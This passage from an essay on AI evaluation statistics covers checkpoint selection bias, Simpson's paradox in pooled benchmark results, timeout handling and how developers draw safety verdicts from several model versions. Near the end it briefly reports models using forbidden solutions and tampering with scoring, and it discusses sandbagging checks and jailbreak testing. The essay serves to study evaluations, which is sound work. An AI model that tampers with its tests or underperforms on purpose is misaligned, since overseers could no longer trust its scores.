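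Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, separated luck from real improvement in language models. They used 75 training runs, mostly on mathematics, each with 10 to 31 checkpoints. For each run, they split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this with 200 different splits.

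| Questions used for the comparison | Gain over the final checkpoint | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The half used to choose the checkpoint | 1.33 points | 0.92 to 1.80 |
| The other half | 0.05 points | −0.22 to 0.34 |

Almost all of the gain disappeared on questions that were not used to choose the checkpoint. Scoring the checkpoint on the same questions used to choose it would have led to a reported improvement of more than a point, when the true improvement was close to zero.

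In 60 of the mathematics runs, Chang and colleagues chose the checkpoint using a separate set of questions. Increasing that set from 32 questions to about 310 raised test accuracy by 0.32 points. The chosen checkpoint scored 0.71 points higher than the one with the lowest validation loss, a common alternative measure, but only 0.01 points higher than the final checkpoint, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35. In a repeat with 12 new runs on commonsense questions, the gain over the final checkpoint was 0.09 points, again too small to distinguish from zero.

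These models learned from small datasets and did not usually get much worse late in training. The DEAS result shows that keeping the final checkpoint can be a serious mistake when a model does get much worse. In both settings, scoring the chosen checkpoint on items that weren't used to choose it would show whether the choice had really helped.

### Naming several possible winners

Correcting the top score does not show which model is best. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (ICML 2026) used data modelled on six tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that the top-ranked model was actually the best between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task.

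The paper proposes publishing a confidence set, a list of every model that could plausibly be the best. To build one, a leaderboard's operators repeatedly draw a random sample of the test prompts and recalculate all the models' scores on that sample. This shows how much the differences between models vary by chance. They drop a model only if it trails another by more than chance could reasonably explain, after allowing for the many comparisons.

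A 95% confidence set should include the true best model in at least 95% of repeated tests, and the sets in the study met this standard. They were large, containing 8 to 35 models. Leaderboards could adopt the method immediately, since it needs only each model's score on each prompt.

The list can be much shorter when the leader is clearly ahead. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, an earlier paper on such lists, reduced the list to one model for Chatbot Arena's ratings.

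A confidence set compares models with one another, so it does not show whether any of them meets a fixed pass mark. In the example of ten identical configurations, all ten are tied for best but fall short of 55%.

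## Pooling unequal mixes of configurations

An evaluator can test two models many times, report every run and still name the wrong winner. This can happen when the evaluator pools each model's runs, but one model made a larger share of its runs with a strong scaffold. This is called Simpson's paradox, in which one side leads in every subgroup but trails in the pooled results because the two sides have different mixes of subgroups.

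### A lead that comes from the mix

Suppose an evaluator runs models X and Y 100 times each, using a strong scaffold for some runs and a weak one for the rest.

| | Model X solves | Model Y solves | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong scaffold | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | −10 points |
| Weak scaffold | 3 of 10 (30%) | 36 of 90 (40%) | −10 points |
| All runs | 75 of 100 (75%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | +30 points |

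Y is better with either scaffold, yet X's pooled score is 30 points higher because X made 90% of its runs with the strong scaffold and Y made only 10%. The 50-point difference between the scaffolds is larger than most real scaffold differences, but Hardy and colleagues' estimates suggest that the scaffold often matters more than the model on individual tasks.

A short formula separates the effect of the models from the effect of the mix. Write $w_{X,g}$ for the share of X's runs that used scaffold $g$, and $r_{X,g}$ for X's success rate with it. X's pooled rate is $R_X = \sum_g w_{X,g}\,r_{X,g}$, and likewise for Y. If $\bar{w}_g$ and $\bar{r}_g$ are the averages of the two models' values, then

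$$R_X - R_Y = \underbrace{\sum_g \bar{w}_g\,(r_{X,g} - r_{Y,g})}_{\text{performance}} + \underbrace{\sum_g \bar{r}_g\,(w_{X,g} - w_{Y,g})}_{\text{mix}}$$

In the example, each scaffold has an average share of 50%, so the performance part is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−10) = −10 points. The average success rate is 85% with the strong scaffold and 35% with the weak one. X's share of strong runs is 80 percentage points higher than Y's, so the mix part is 0.8 × 85 − 0.8 × 35 = +40 points. The two parts add up to the 30-point lead.

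The performance part would be −10 with any weights, because X trails Y by 10 points with both scaffolds. If the gaps differed, the performance part would depend on the weights, so an evaluator who uses this formula should state them. The mix part is zero if both models get the same mix. With half of each model's runs in each scaffold, X would score 55% and Y 65%.

Pooling can reverse a comparison, but it cannot raise a score above that of the best configuration, because a pooled rate is a weighted average of the configurations' rates. X's pooled rate must fall between 30% and 80%, whatever the mix.

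This limit applies to the measured rates, which can be too high if the configurations ran on different items. In the ten-task test, if A attempted only tasks 1 to 5 and B only tasks 6 to 10, the pooled score would be 100%, although each configuration scores 60% on the full test.

### From Yule to Berkeley

The statistician Udny Yule described a related effect in 1903. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) explains that in Yule's version, the subgroups show no difference, and one appears only after pooling. Edward Simpson wrote about the problem in 1951, and it became known as Simpson's paradox in the 1970s.

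Simpson's paper also showed that whether to use a pooled table or separate ones can depend on what the numbers describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* works through his medical example. About 61% of treated men recover, compared with 57% of untreated men, and the rates for women are 44% and 40%. Treatment seems to help both sexes, but the pooled recovery rate is 50% with or without it. Simpson had first used the same counts to describe a pack of 52 playing cards, some of which a baby had dirtied. Among the dirty cards, 61% of the plain cards and 57% of the court cards are red, and among the clean ones the figures are 44% and 40%. The pooled table is clearly the right one for the cards, because half of the plain cards and half of the court cards in any pack are red.

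The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025) gives the counts for six departments, which together admitted 44.5% of men and 30.4% of women. Four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. About half of the men applied to the two departments that admitted more than 60% of applicants, compared with 7% of the women.

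The formula above splits the men's lead of about 14 points into −4 points from differences in admission rates within departments and +18 points from differences in where men and women applied. Almost all of the −4 comes from one department, which admitted 82% of women and 62% of men.

### Which table answers the question

Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, argues that statistics alone cannot settle which table to use, because the choice depends on what causes what. In the medical example, a patient's sex may affect both the chance of treatment and the chance of recovery, but the treatment does not change anyone's sex. Comparing men with men and women with women therefore removes a distortion. If the same counts instead came from grouping patients by high or low blood pressure after treatment, splitting the table could hide a benefit, because the treatment may work by lowering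 blood pressure.

For models and scaffolds, the question is whether the mix is part of what someone is judging.

| Why X has more runs with the strong scaffold | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| The evaluator happened to schedule them that way | Within each scaffold, or with the same mix for both models |
| Each model chooses its own scaffold, and X chooses better | Pooled, on the same tasks |
| X's maker installs the strong scaffold for most customers | Pooled for a customer who has to accept the default; within each scaffold for one who can choose |

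A team that can choose freely should install Y with the strong scaffold, which solves 90% of tasks. A customer who must take whatever the maker installs would do better with X, if the two makers' customers have similar tasks. The split table would mislead that customer, because they are unlikely to get Y's best configuration.

The mix of topics can also affect a comparison, even when both models answer the same questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) uses *BenchHub*, a collection of benchmark questions sorted by subject, and reports that 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. For those pairs, the overall winner depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains.

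The mix of prompts on a public leaderboard depends on who uses it. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that about 30% of the prompts in a large LMArena dataset concerned programming. More than 1,000 were greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those comparisons. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users set their own weights for each kind of prompt, and tried it with ten practitioners. LMArena's mix may suit a programmer, but someone choosing a model for legal work would need a different one.

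### Pull requests from five coding agents

*Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI coding agents, comes close to a full reversal, with different systems as its subgroups. It examined 33,596 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a software project's maintainers can merge or reject, and compared those that credited a co-author, usually a human, with those that credited only the agent.

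| Agent | Share with a co-author | Merged, with co-author | Merged, without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% | −4.4 points |
| Copilot | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% | +41.2 |
| Cursor | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% | +3.7 |
| Devin | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% | +33.5 |
| Claude Code | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% | +5.1 |
| All five | 32.0% | 53.8% | 79.8% | −26.0 |

Overall, the merge rate was 26 points lower for pull requests that credited a human co-author. Codex produced 65% of all the pull requests, had a high merge rate and rarely credited a co-author. The formula splits the −26 points into about −40.5 for the mix of agents and +14.5 for differences within agents, so the pooled gap is not evidence that human help makes a pull request less likely to succeed.

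Splitting the results by agent isn't enough either. Devin's 33.5-point advantage shrank to 1.6 points when Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same project. Copilot's advantage fell to 36.2 points within projects, and to 24.4 after they also adjusted for the number of commits, or saved changes, in each pull request. Among pull requests with several commits, Copilot's advantage was 4.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. But only 38 of Copilot's pull requests had several commits and no co-author, so this comparison could have missed a difference of up to about 22 points.

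Adjusting for commits may also remove part of the effect of human help. More than half of Copilot's pull requests without a co-author were drafts marked as unfinished, and separating those from finished work makes sense. But if a human collaborator improves a pull request by adding commits, the extra commits are part of the help. By Pearl's reasoning, an analyst who wants the total effect of human help should not adjust for them. The merge records are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

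Agents can also receive different kinds of work. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that maintainers accepted 82% of documentation changes but only 66% of fixes. Fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's work, a larger share than for other agents. An overall acceptance rate therefore partly depends on what people asked each agent to do. Devin had a lower overall acceptance rate than Codex but a higher rate for changes to software tests (64.7% compared with 59.6%).

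### Arena votes in different languages

Pooling can also combine votes from people who want different things. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed 89,193 Arena votes that had a clear winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages. Two votes cancel if they are for different models in the same pair. The share of votes that cancel is given as nearly two thirds in the paper's abstract and 72% in its introduction.

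When Moondra and colleagues fitted a separate ranking to each language, the votes within a language agreed with one another much more, and the gap between the best and worst models widened greatly. Grok 4 ranked third globally but last for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hausa.

The cancelled votes are weaker evidence of disagreement than they seem. If a model won 64 of every 100 votes in every language, the 36 losing votes would cancel 36 winning ones, so 72% of votes would cancel even though the languages did not differ. Arena also tends to match models of similar strength, as Moondra and colleagues acknowledge, which makes close results more common.

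The results by language are more informative but probably overstate the agreement. Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, and some groups had as few as 50 votes. A ranking of 52 models has 51 adjustable gaps between scores, so it can often fit 50 votes almost perfectly, whatever the voters' preferences. In the group for creative writing in Italian, voters preferred one model to a second and a third to a fourth, but no vote compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. The fitted ranking still put all four in order. Random groups of votes produced smaller gaps between models than language groups did, which suggests that some of the language effect is real. Testing the rankings on votes not used to fit them would show how much of it is.

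The study pools over voters rather than configurations. In a direct contest between two models, every vote involves both, so a model that wins in every language must also win overall, however uneven the mix of languages. Pooling can still hide a minority of voters who prefer the other model. A global rating also depends on indirect comparisons through other models, which don't carry the same guarantee.

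Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the single global ranking with a small portfolio. They say that five rankings cover more than 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one of the five gave the actual winner a probability of 65% or more. Because only one of the five has to be right, coverage can be high by chance. Five random orderings that always gave their predicted winner at least 65% would cover $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 97% of votes. At this threshold, the greedy selection method chose rankings based on votes in Thai, Dutch creative tasks, Japanese mathematics, Arabic coding and Romanian questions needing specialist knowledge. It is hard to see why these should represent Arena's voters as a whole, so 96% coverage is poor evidence that voters fall into five groups.

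They also propose portfolios of models. Their estimates of how many votes each set would satisfy are below.

| Models chosen by | First six | First ten |
|---|---|---|
| Global ranking | 21% | 35% |
| Integer program | 39% | 52% |
| Greedy method, adding the most useful model each time | 61% | 74% |

Here too, a vote counts if any model in the set would satisfy the voter. Because each voter saw only two models, the researchers used the fitted rankings to guess what that voter would think of the others. Variety probably explains much of the gain, since three of the global top six are versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A fairer baseline would include only the best version from each developer.

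### A loss averaged with a gain

In a study of bias, the subgroups were types of question. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small models to avoid gender bias and checked for side effects on bias about other attributes, such as age, religion and physical appearance. They used BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about people. Half of the questions are ambiguous, and the right answer to these is that there is not enough information. The other half give enough detail to identify the right person.

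After the training, accuracy on the ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell in all three models (p < 0.001 for each), most of all in Llama 3.1 8B. Pooling all the questions hid this side effect, because pooled accuracy rose for every attribute in every model.

| Llama 3.1 8B, physical appearance | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 57.6% | 43.3% | −14.3 points |
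| Clear questions | 68.0% | 88.2% | +20.3 |
| All questions | 62.8% | 65.7% | +3.0 |

Llama also became less accurate on ambiguous questions about disability and sexual orientation. It would show this pattern of gains and losses if it had become more willing to name a person, whether or not the question justified it. The benchmark treats that willingness as bias on the ambiguous questions.

The pooled figure in Paraschou and colleagues' study averages a loss on one type of question with a larger gain on the other. They describe this as an example of Simpson's paradox, but each type makes up half of the questions both before and after training, so none of the change comes from a shift in the mix. If accuracy had fallen on both types, the pooled accuracy would have fallen too. The study pools over contexts rather than configurations, and its results should be split by type because an improvement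 of one kind does not make up for harm of another.

The mix was slightly unequal for another model, Mistral 7B. Before training, it often failed to answer in the required format, and the published counts imply that the accuracy figures exclude those responses. On physical appearance, Mistral gave valid answers to 757 of the 788 ambiguous questions but only 714 of the 788 clear ones. Counting invalid answers as wrong would raise its pooled improvement from 6.5 to 11.0 points and reduce its loss on ambiguous questions from 11.0 to 7.6 points.

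### Runs that drop out of the score

Missing results can create an unequal mix even when an evaluator gives every model the same items. Suppose models X and Y each attempt 50 easy and 50 hard items. X runs out of time on 40 of the hard ones, and the evaluator excludes those runs.

| | Easy items | Hard items | All scored runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 45 of 50 (90%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 49 of 60 (82%) |
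| Y | 46 of 50 (92%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 71 of 100 (71%) |

Y does better on both kinds of item, but X has the higher score because most of its hard items timed out and were left out of the score. If the timeouts counted as failures, X would score 49%. Whether a run finishes depends partly on the model, so scoring only finished runs is like splitting patients by their blood pressure after treatment. The same problem inflated the 82% that the released o3 scored on ARC-AGI-1 at high reasoning effort.

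*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of all failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, ended in a timeout. The share was 68% for the Claude Code scaffold and 18% for Gemini CLI, though each ran a different set of models. If two scaffolds each solved 50 of 100 tasks and had these timeout shares, excluding the timeouts would raise their scores to 76% and 55%, creating a 21-point gap between equally successful systems.

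Counting timeouts as failures is fairer, but the score then depends on the time limit. With the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the Codex scaffold than in the Terminus-2 scaffold. Most of that gap closed when Buchanan and colleagues allowed 32 times as long. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap fell from 30 points to 5. Codex's advantage was mainly speed, which matters to a user in a hurry but is weaker evidence of which tasks the model can eventually solve.

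Evaluations can also score technical faults as the model's decisions. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), language models ran companies in a simulated supply chain. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls failed, as did 8 of GPT-6 Luna's. The software treated each failure as an order for zero goods and recorded a broken rule, which made both models, especially DeepSeek, look more erratic than they were. Luna's failures came from a limit on requests per minute and stopped once the researchers stayed within it. Seven of DeepSeek's calls still failed in the next round because it used its whole output allowance on hidden reasoning and never gave an answer. A user would have had the same problem, so it is reasonable to count those seven failures against the model.

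Evaluators can handle runs lost to faults outside the model in several ways. Suppose 60 of 100 planned runs succeed, 20 fail and 20 are lost.

| Treatment of the 20 lost runs | Reported score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 75% |
| Count them as failures | 60% |
| Report the lowest and highest possible scores | 60% to 80% |
| Run them again | Somewhere from 60% to 80% |

*Group of Skills* (2026) excludes infrastructure failures but counts timeouts as failures. Excluding infrastructure failures works if they occur at random. However, longer runs are more likely to be interrupted by an outage, and they are often the hard ones, so even faults unrelated to the model can leave a set of items that is easier on average.

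*From Evidence to Action* (2026) counts every unscored run as unsuccessful when it compares scaffolds. It also reports the share of planned runs that received a score, which was 99.5% in its additional experiments, so the way unscored runs are counted could make little difference there. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) repeats a lost run once and, if the repeat also fails, reports the lowest and highest possible scores. None of its 1,080 runs needed this.

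Repeating the lost runs keeps the mix equal but can require many extra runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) needed 768 scored runs for its eight main agents and discarded another 349 because of interruptions, errors or faults in the marking. An evaluator could also keep repeating runs until a model did well. *Accelerate Bench* guards against this by using completion time and status, never scores, to choose which runs count.

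## Safety verdicts drawn from several versions of a model

A developer deciding whether to release a model usually has test results from several checkpoints, some with safety training and some without. The developer uses these results to argue that the model lacks certain dangerous abilities and behaves safely in use. An average across the checkpoints is a poor basis for either argument.

### Why the average understates the risk

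Suppose an evaluator tests five configurations of a model for a dangerous skill, and any score above 50% is concerning. Four of them score 10% and the fifth scores 60%. The average is only 20%, but someone who wants to misuse the model will choose the fifth configuration. An evaluator who claims that a model lacks an ability should therefore report the best result from any configuration.

A claim that a model behaves safely depends on its worst configuration. If ten configurations have a mean harm rate of 0.1%, nine may cause no harm while the tenth causes harm in 1% of conversations. A company that uses the tenth for a million conversations should expect 10,000 harmful ones, rather than the 1,000 calculated from the average.

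The average does put some limit on the worst case. Write $h_c$ for configuration $c$'s harm rate, $\lambda_c$ for its weight and $\bar{h}$ for the average. Harm rates can't be negative, so one configuration's contribution to the average, $\lambda_c h_c$, cannot exceed the whole average, and

$$h_c \;\le\; \frac{\bar{h}}{\lambda_c}$$

With ten equally weighted settings, the worst setting's harm rate can be up to ten times the average. If the weights reflect how much people use each setting, a setting that handles 1% of conversations could have a harm rate of 10% while the average stays at 0.1%. The weighted average is still the right figure for estimating the total number of harmful responses.

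Selection bias is less harmful in a test of dangerous abilities than on a leaderboard, because it makes the verdict too cautious. An untested scaffold or prompt could still produce a higher score than any measured.

The same logic applies when a model can reach a danger level in more than one way. OpenAI counts a model's cybersecurity abilities as Critical if, without detailed human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. Ruling out Critical requires a low result on both, and averaging a high result with a low one would hide the danger.

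Some safety tests partly account for the worst case. StrongReject measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. According to *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a critique from December 2024, OpenAI scores each prompt against only the most effective 10% of techniques. If 18 of 20 techniques never work and two always do, the model resists 90% of attempts but scores zero.

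An average over types of request can also hide a weakness. In one of OpenAI's harder refusal tests, o3 and o1 both avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time overall. On threatening hate speech, o3 scored only 82%, compared with 91% for o1, while on instructions for self-harm it scored 100%, compared with 85% for o1.

### The o1 system card

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. When OpenAI released o1 with its card in December 2024, readers noticed that o1 scored below the earlier o1-preview on several tests. The analyst Dylan Patel asked what had made the model worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that some of the benchmarks "were not run on the release version of o1", as *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* recounts. OpenAI had used an earlier checkpoint, which Roon said was worse at following instructions.

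The affected results included OpenAI's preparedness evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities. In the card, OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy. The critique's author objects that OpenAI published these results under o1's name, alongside its release, although they came from a weaker model. He had written a full draft before realising this. On 11 December he asked OpenAI which results covered the released model or o1 pro, its more powerful variant, and two days later he had received no substantive answer.

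OpenAI held that the earlier results still applied to the released model. Roon added that the preparedness tests exist to certify that a model isn't dangerous, and that rapid progress left little time to redo them. He also said the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

That assurance helps a customer but weakens the safety argument, because a low score for a weaker checkpoint cannot rule out an ability in a stronger one. Better instruction-following could raise scores a great deal in these tests, since a model that misuses its tools will fail tasks it could otherwise solve. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, estimated that about 70% of the failures in its own o1 tests were probably spurious, including failures to use tools correctly. If a model solved 40% of tasks and 70% of its failures were spurious, fixing them all could raise its score to as much as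 82%.

OpenAI may well have been right that o1 posed little danger. It could have supported that conclusion by rerunning a sample of the tests on the released version and showing that the scores barely changed or stayed far below the level of concern.

The later card for o3 and o4-mini came closer to this. OpenAI tested intermediate checkpoints and then ran its automated tests on the versions it planned to launch, but slower tests by people still covered earlier versions. METR spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints, and outside testers who compared how safely the models handled images used several checkpoints of each model. OpenAI combined the results for those checkpoints, so a reader cannot tell whether the last one was safer or less safe than the group as a whole.

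In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, recorded which developers had run their final safety tests on the version they released. Its tables include confirmation of this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and GLM-4.6, but not for Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The missing confirmation may reflect a lack of disclosure as much as a lack of testing.

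### How Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6

Safety training can make a capable model look incapable, because a refusal counts as a failure. Developers also test "helpful-only" versions, which lack this training and answer requests that the released model would refuse. These versions show what someone might get from the released model by getting around its refusals.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of several helpful-only checkpoints, several checkpoints with safety training, and the final version. Some checkpoints did better on biology and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work. Anthropic considered "all scores achieved by any model snapshot" in its assessment.

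Taking the best score on each benchmark across several checkpoints may combine strengths that no single checkpoint had. The result would mislead a customer, but it works well for ruling out danger, because if the best score on every test is below the level of concern, every checkpoint is below it too. The method can raise a false alarm when a threat requires two skills at once. One of Anthropic's biology tests requires an answer to meet two conditions. All the models met one or the other, but none reliably met both, so scoring the conditions separately would have overstated the danger.

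After choosing the best checkpoint, an evaluator also has to decide how to combine each checkpoint's repeated runs. Anthropic combined them differently from test to test.

| Test | Version | How Anthropic combined the results | Result | Level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Highest-scoring checkpoint | Best of 5 runs | 0.79 and 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | Highest-scoring checkpoint | Mean | 48.3% | 22.1% |
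| Experts planning virology work | Earlier helpful-only checkpoint | Mean over participants | 6.6 critical errors | Below 1.8 |
| 45 hard software tasks | Not specified | Mean over trials | 21.24 solved | Above 22.5 |
| Speeding up code | Not specified | Best run | 190× or 427×, depending on scaffold | 100× |

The last row shows how much the scaffold can matter. Anthropic estimates that a speed-up of 200× represents about 8 hours of expert work and 300× about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 scored just below the 8-hour mark with Anthropic's standard scaffold and well above the 40-hour mark with an experimental one. Anthropic concluded that the available tools may have been limiting the model's performance.

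In its tests of AI research skills, Anthropic ran each task 30 times and usually reported the best run. This keeps a software fault in one run from lowering the reported score, but a single run in which the model cheats can set that score. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had used forbidden solutions in two parts of a code-optimisation test. METR, which scores successful cheating as zero, found that o3 had tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs of a similar task.

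Scoring a model by its best run instead of its average can also reverse a verdict. On one version of a forecasting task, Opus 4.6 passed because it beat the expert standard in a single trial. It would almost certainly have failed on its average score.

The software test used an average, and that choice probably decided the result. The stated rule was to run ten trials, but the average of 21.24 cannot come from ten whole numbers, though it can come from 25. If the number of tasks solved varied between trials with a standard deviation of only 0.8, the best of ten trials would be expected to reach the 22.5 mark. An average is defensible here because Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could solve most of these tasks reliably, but it would be a poor choice for ruling out a single dangerous success.

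An average over people has the same weakness. In the virology trial, a mean of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18 doesn't show how the most successful participant did. The trial is also a weak comparison between models, because participants had different amounts of time.

| Model helping the experts | Time allowed | Mean critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
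| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

The errors fall in exactly the order of the time allowed, so Opus 4.6 may not have been less helpful than Opus 4.5.

Most of the automated tests could no longer rule out the next level of danger, so Anthropic relied more on people. For autonomous AI research, the main evidence was a survey of 16 staff, who judged whether three months of better tools could let Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered positively. All five either had been using an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic, and Anthropic reported a final count of zero out of 16. Because Anthropic rechecked only the positive answers, the recheck could only lower the count. Anthropic called the case "more tenuous than for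 any previous model".

Anthropic also checked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the card, quotes a passage describing a sample of 1,000 transcripts from four versions of the model: two partly trained checkpoints, the final version and a helpful-only version. If such a check found no sandbagging, the 95% upper limit on the pooled rate would be about 0.3%. The limit for any one version would be about 1.2% if each supplied 250 transcripts. A clean pooled sample is therefore weaker evidence about the released model than a clean sample of 1,000 transcripts from that model alone.

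### Which version the newest cards describe

Developers now often test ability and behaviour on different versions of the same model. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used the helpful-only version to measure whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself, and the fully trained version to test whether it would agree to run one. The helpful-only version fell well short of the required ability, and the fully trained version refused.

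This combination is sound. Removing safety training is unlikely to make a model less capable, so the helpful-only score is a reasonable ceiling for the released model. If the helpful-only version lacks the ability, the safety argument doesn't depend on refusals. But once a later helpful-only version can run a campaign, the argument will depend entirely on refusals and filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the helpful-only version was already more capable at this than Opus 5, though slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

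A model can behave worst in an ordinary product setting. Anthropic's website adds standing instructions to every request, and Opus 5 handled harmful requests better there than through the developer interface without such instructions. A claim that Opus 5 is safe wherever people use it should rest on the results without these instructions.

Testers can make a behaviour test deliberately severe by leaving out protections. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the safeguards in its products, and the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Customers should get a safer system than this result suggests, but how much safer depends on the safeguards that the test left out.

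Anthropic's paired releases of Fable and Mythos require more care because the two models share the same weights. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deception, and inferred from the shared weights that Fable 5 would behave similarly. This inference is reasonable for requests that Fable 5 answers itself. Some flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 instead, but this probably had little effect on the overall level of misaligned behaviour, since Opus 4.8's level was similar.

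The difference between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 is much larger for dangerous skills. In the results table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, three scores in the Fable 5.2 column belong to Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic labels them as such. They are 76.3% and 89.6% on two cybersecurity tests and 85.1% on protein design. These scores are right for judging what the underlying model can do, but Fable customers should not expect them with the filters on. By comparison, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% on a general science test and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%.

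A comparison between two models also needs matching safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a new test, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear from this sentence whether Astra had production safeguards. If it did, they may account for part of the improvement. The number of runs also matters, because no failures in 100 runs would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

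A developer can name the correct version of a model but test it with the wrong settings. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. It also updated some of its alignment tests after first publishing the model's card, so readers comparing models across editions of the card have to check which edition of the test was used for each model.

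### One attempt, twelve attempts or a consensus

The number of attempts can change a safety verdict even when everyone tests the same version. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 tables list what each company disclosed.

| Company | Cybersecurity challenges | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least one success in 30 attempts | One success in 5 for long virology tasks |
| OpenAI | At least one success in 12 attempts | Consensus of 32 for multiple-choice biology; often one attempt for AI self-improvement |
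| Google DeepMind, Meta | No method mentioned | No method mentioned |
| DeepSeek, xAI, Zhipu AI | No tests reported | No tests reported |

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each challenge on any attempt, and a score above 50% is cause for concern. The model would score 5% with one attempt per challenge, 46% with 12 (OpenAI's convention) and 79% with 30 (Anthropic's). It would look safe under OpenAI's convention and dangerous under Anthropic's, so the two companies' scores are not comparable.

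The exact wording of the scoring method can also matter. OpenAI ran each o3 challenge 16 times and recorded the result for 12 attempts "over the best set of rollouts". If this means the 12 most successful of the 16 attempts, a challenge counts as solved whenever any of the 16 succeeded. The hypothetical model would then score 56% and cross the 50% mark.

For a consensus score, the model answers each question 32 times, and the evaluator grades only its most common answer. The last column of the table below assumes that all the wrong answers to a question are the same.

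| Chance of success per attempt | One attempt | At least one of 12 | Consensus of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every question | 20% | 93% | Almost 0% |
| 70% on every question | 70% | Almost 100% | 99% |

If the level of concern is set at 80%, both models look safe on one attempt and dangerous on 12. Under consensus scoring, which takes the most common answer, only the second looks dangerous. The first model's result depends heavily on how often it repeats the same wrong answer. If its wrong answers were all different, the right answer would be the most common on about 99% of questions, so it would look dangerous too.

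The best scoring convention depends on what a misuser could do. A misuser who can see whether an attempt worked and loses nothing by failing can keep trying, so the score for many attempts is the cautious choice. Most cybersecurity challenges meet both conditions. If the first failure would expose the attacker, the score for one attempt is closer to the real risk. Consensus scoring suits a misuser who can ask repeatedly but cannot check the answers. It also suits multiple-choice questions, where counting any success in 12 attempts would mostly reward guessing.

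Pattern Labs, a security firm, tested o3 on 36 cybersecurity challenges and reported average success rates of 51%, 29% and 29% in three categories. It also counted 23 of the challenges, or 64%, as solved. Quoting only the averages would make o3 look considerably less capable. o3 solved none of the four hard challenges, so both figures are consistent with the firm's conclusion that it would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

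Choosing the best configuration can matter as much as the number of attempts. On questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, a helpful-only o3 with web access was the only version of o3 or o4-mini to beat the median expert's score of 42%. Averaging the scores of all the versions would have hidden that result.

### Testing until a checkpoint passes

Developers run many of the same safety tests throughout training and use the results to decide what to fix. Critics object that if a developer keeps training and testing until a checkpoint passes, the pass is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

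Luck is part of the problem. Suppose a test has 50 scenarios and a checkpoint passes only if it behaves well in all of them. A checkpoint that misbehaves in 5% of scenarios has a $0.95^{50}$, or 7.7%, chance of passing. If the developer tests 20 such checkpoints, each on new scenarios, and releases the first that passes, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.077)^{20} \approx 80\%$$

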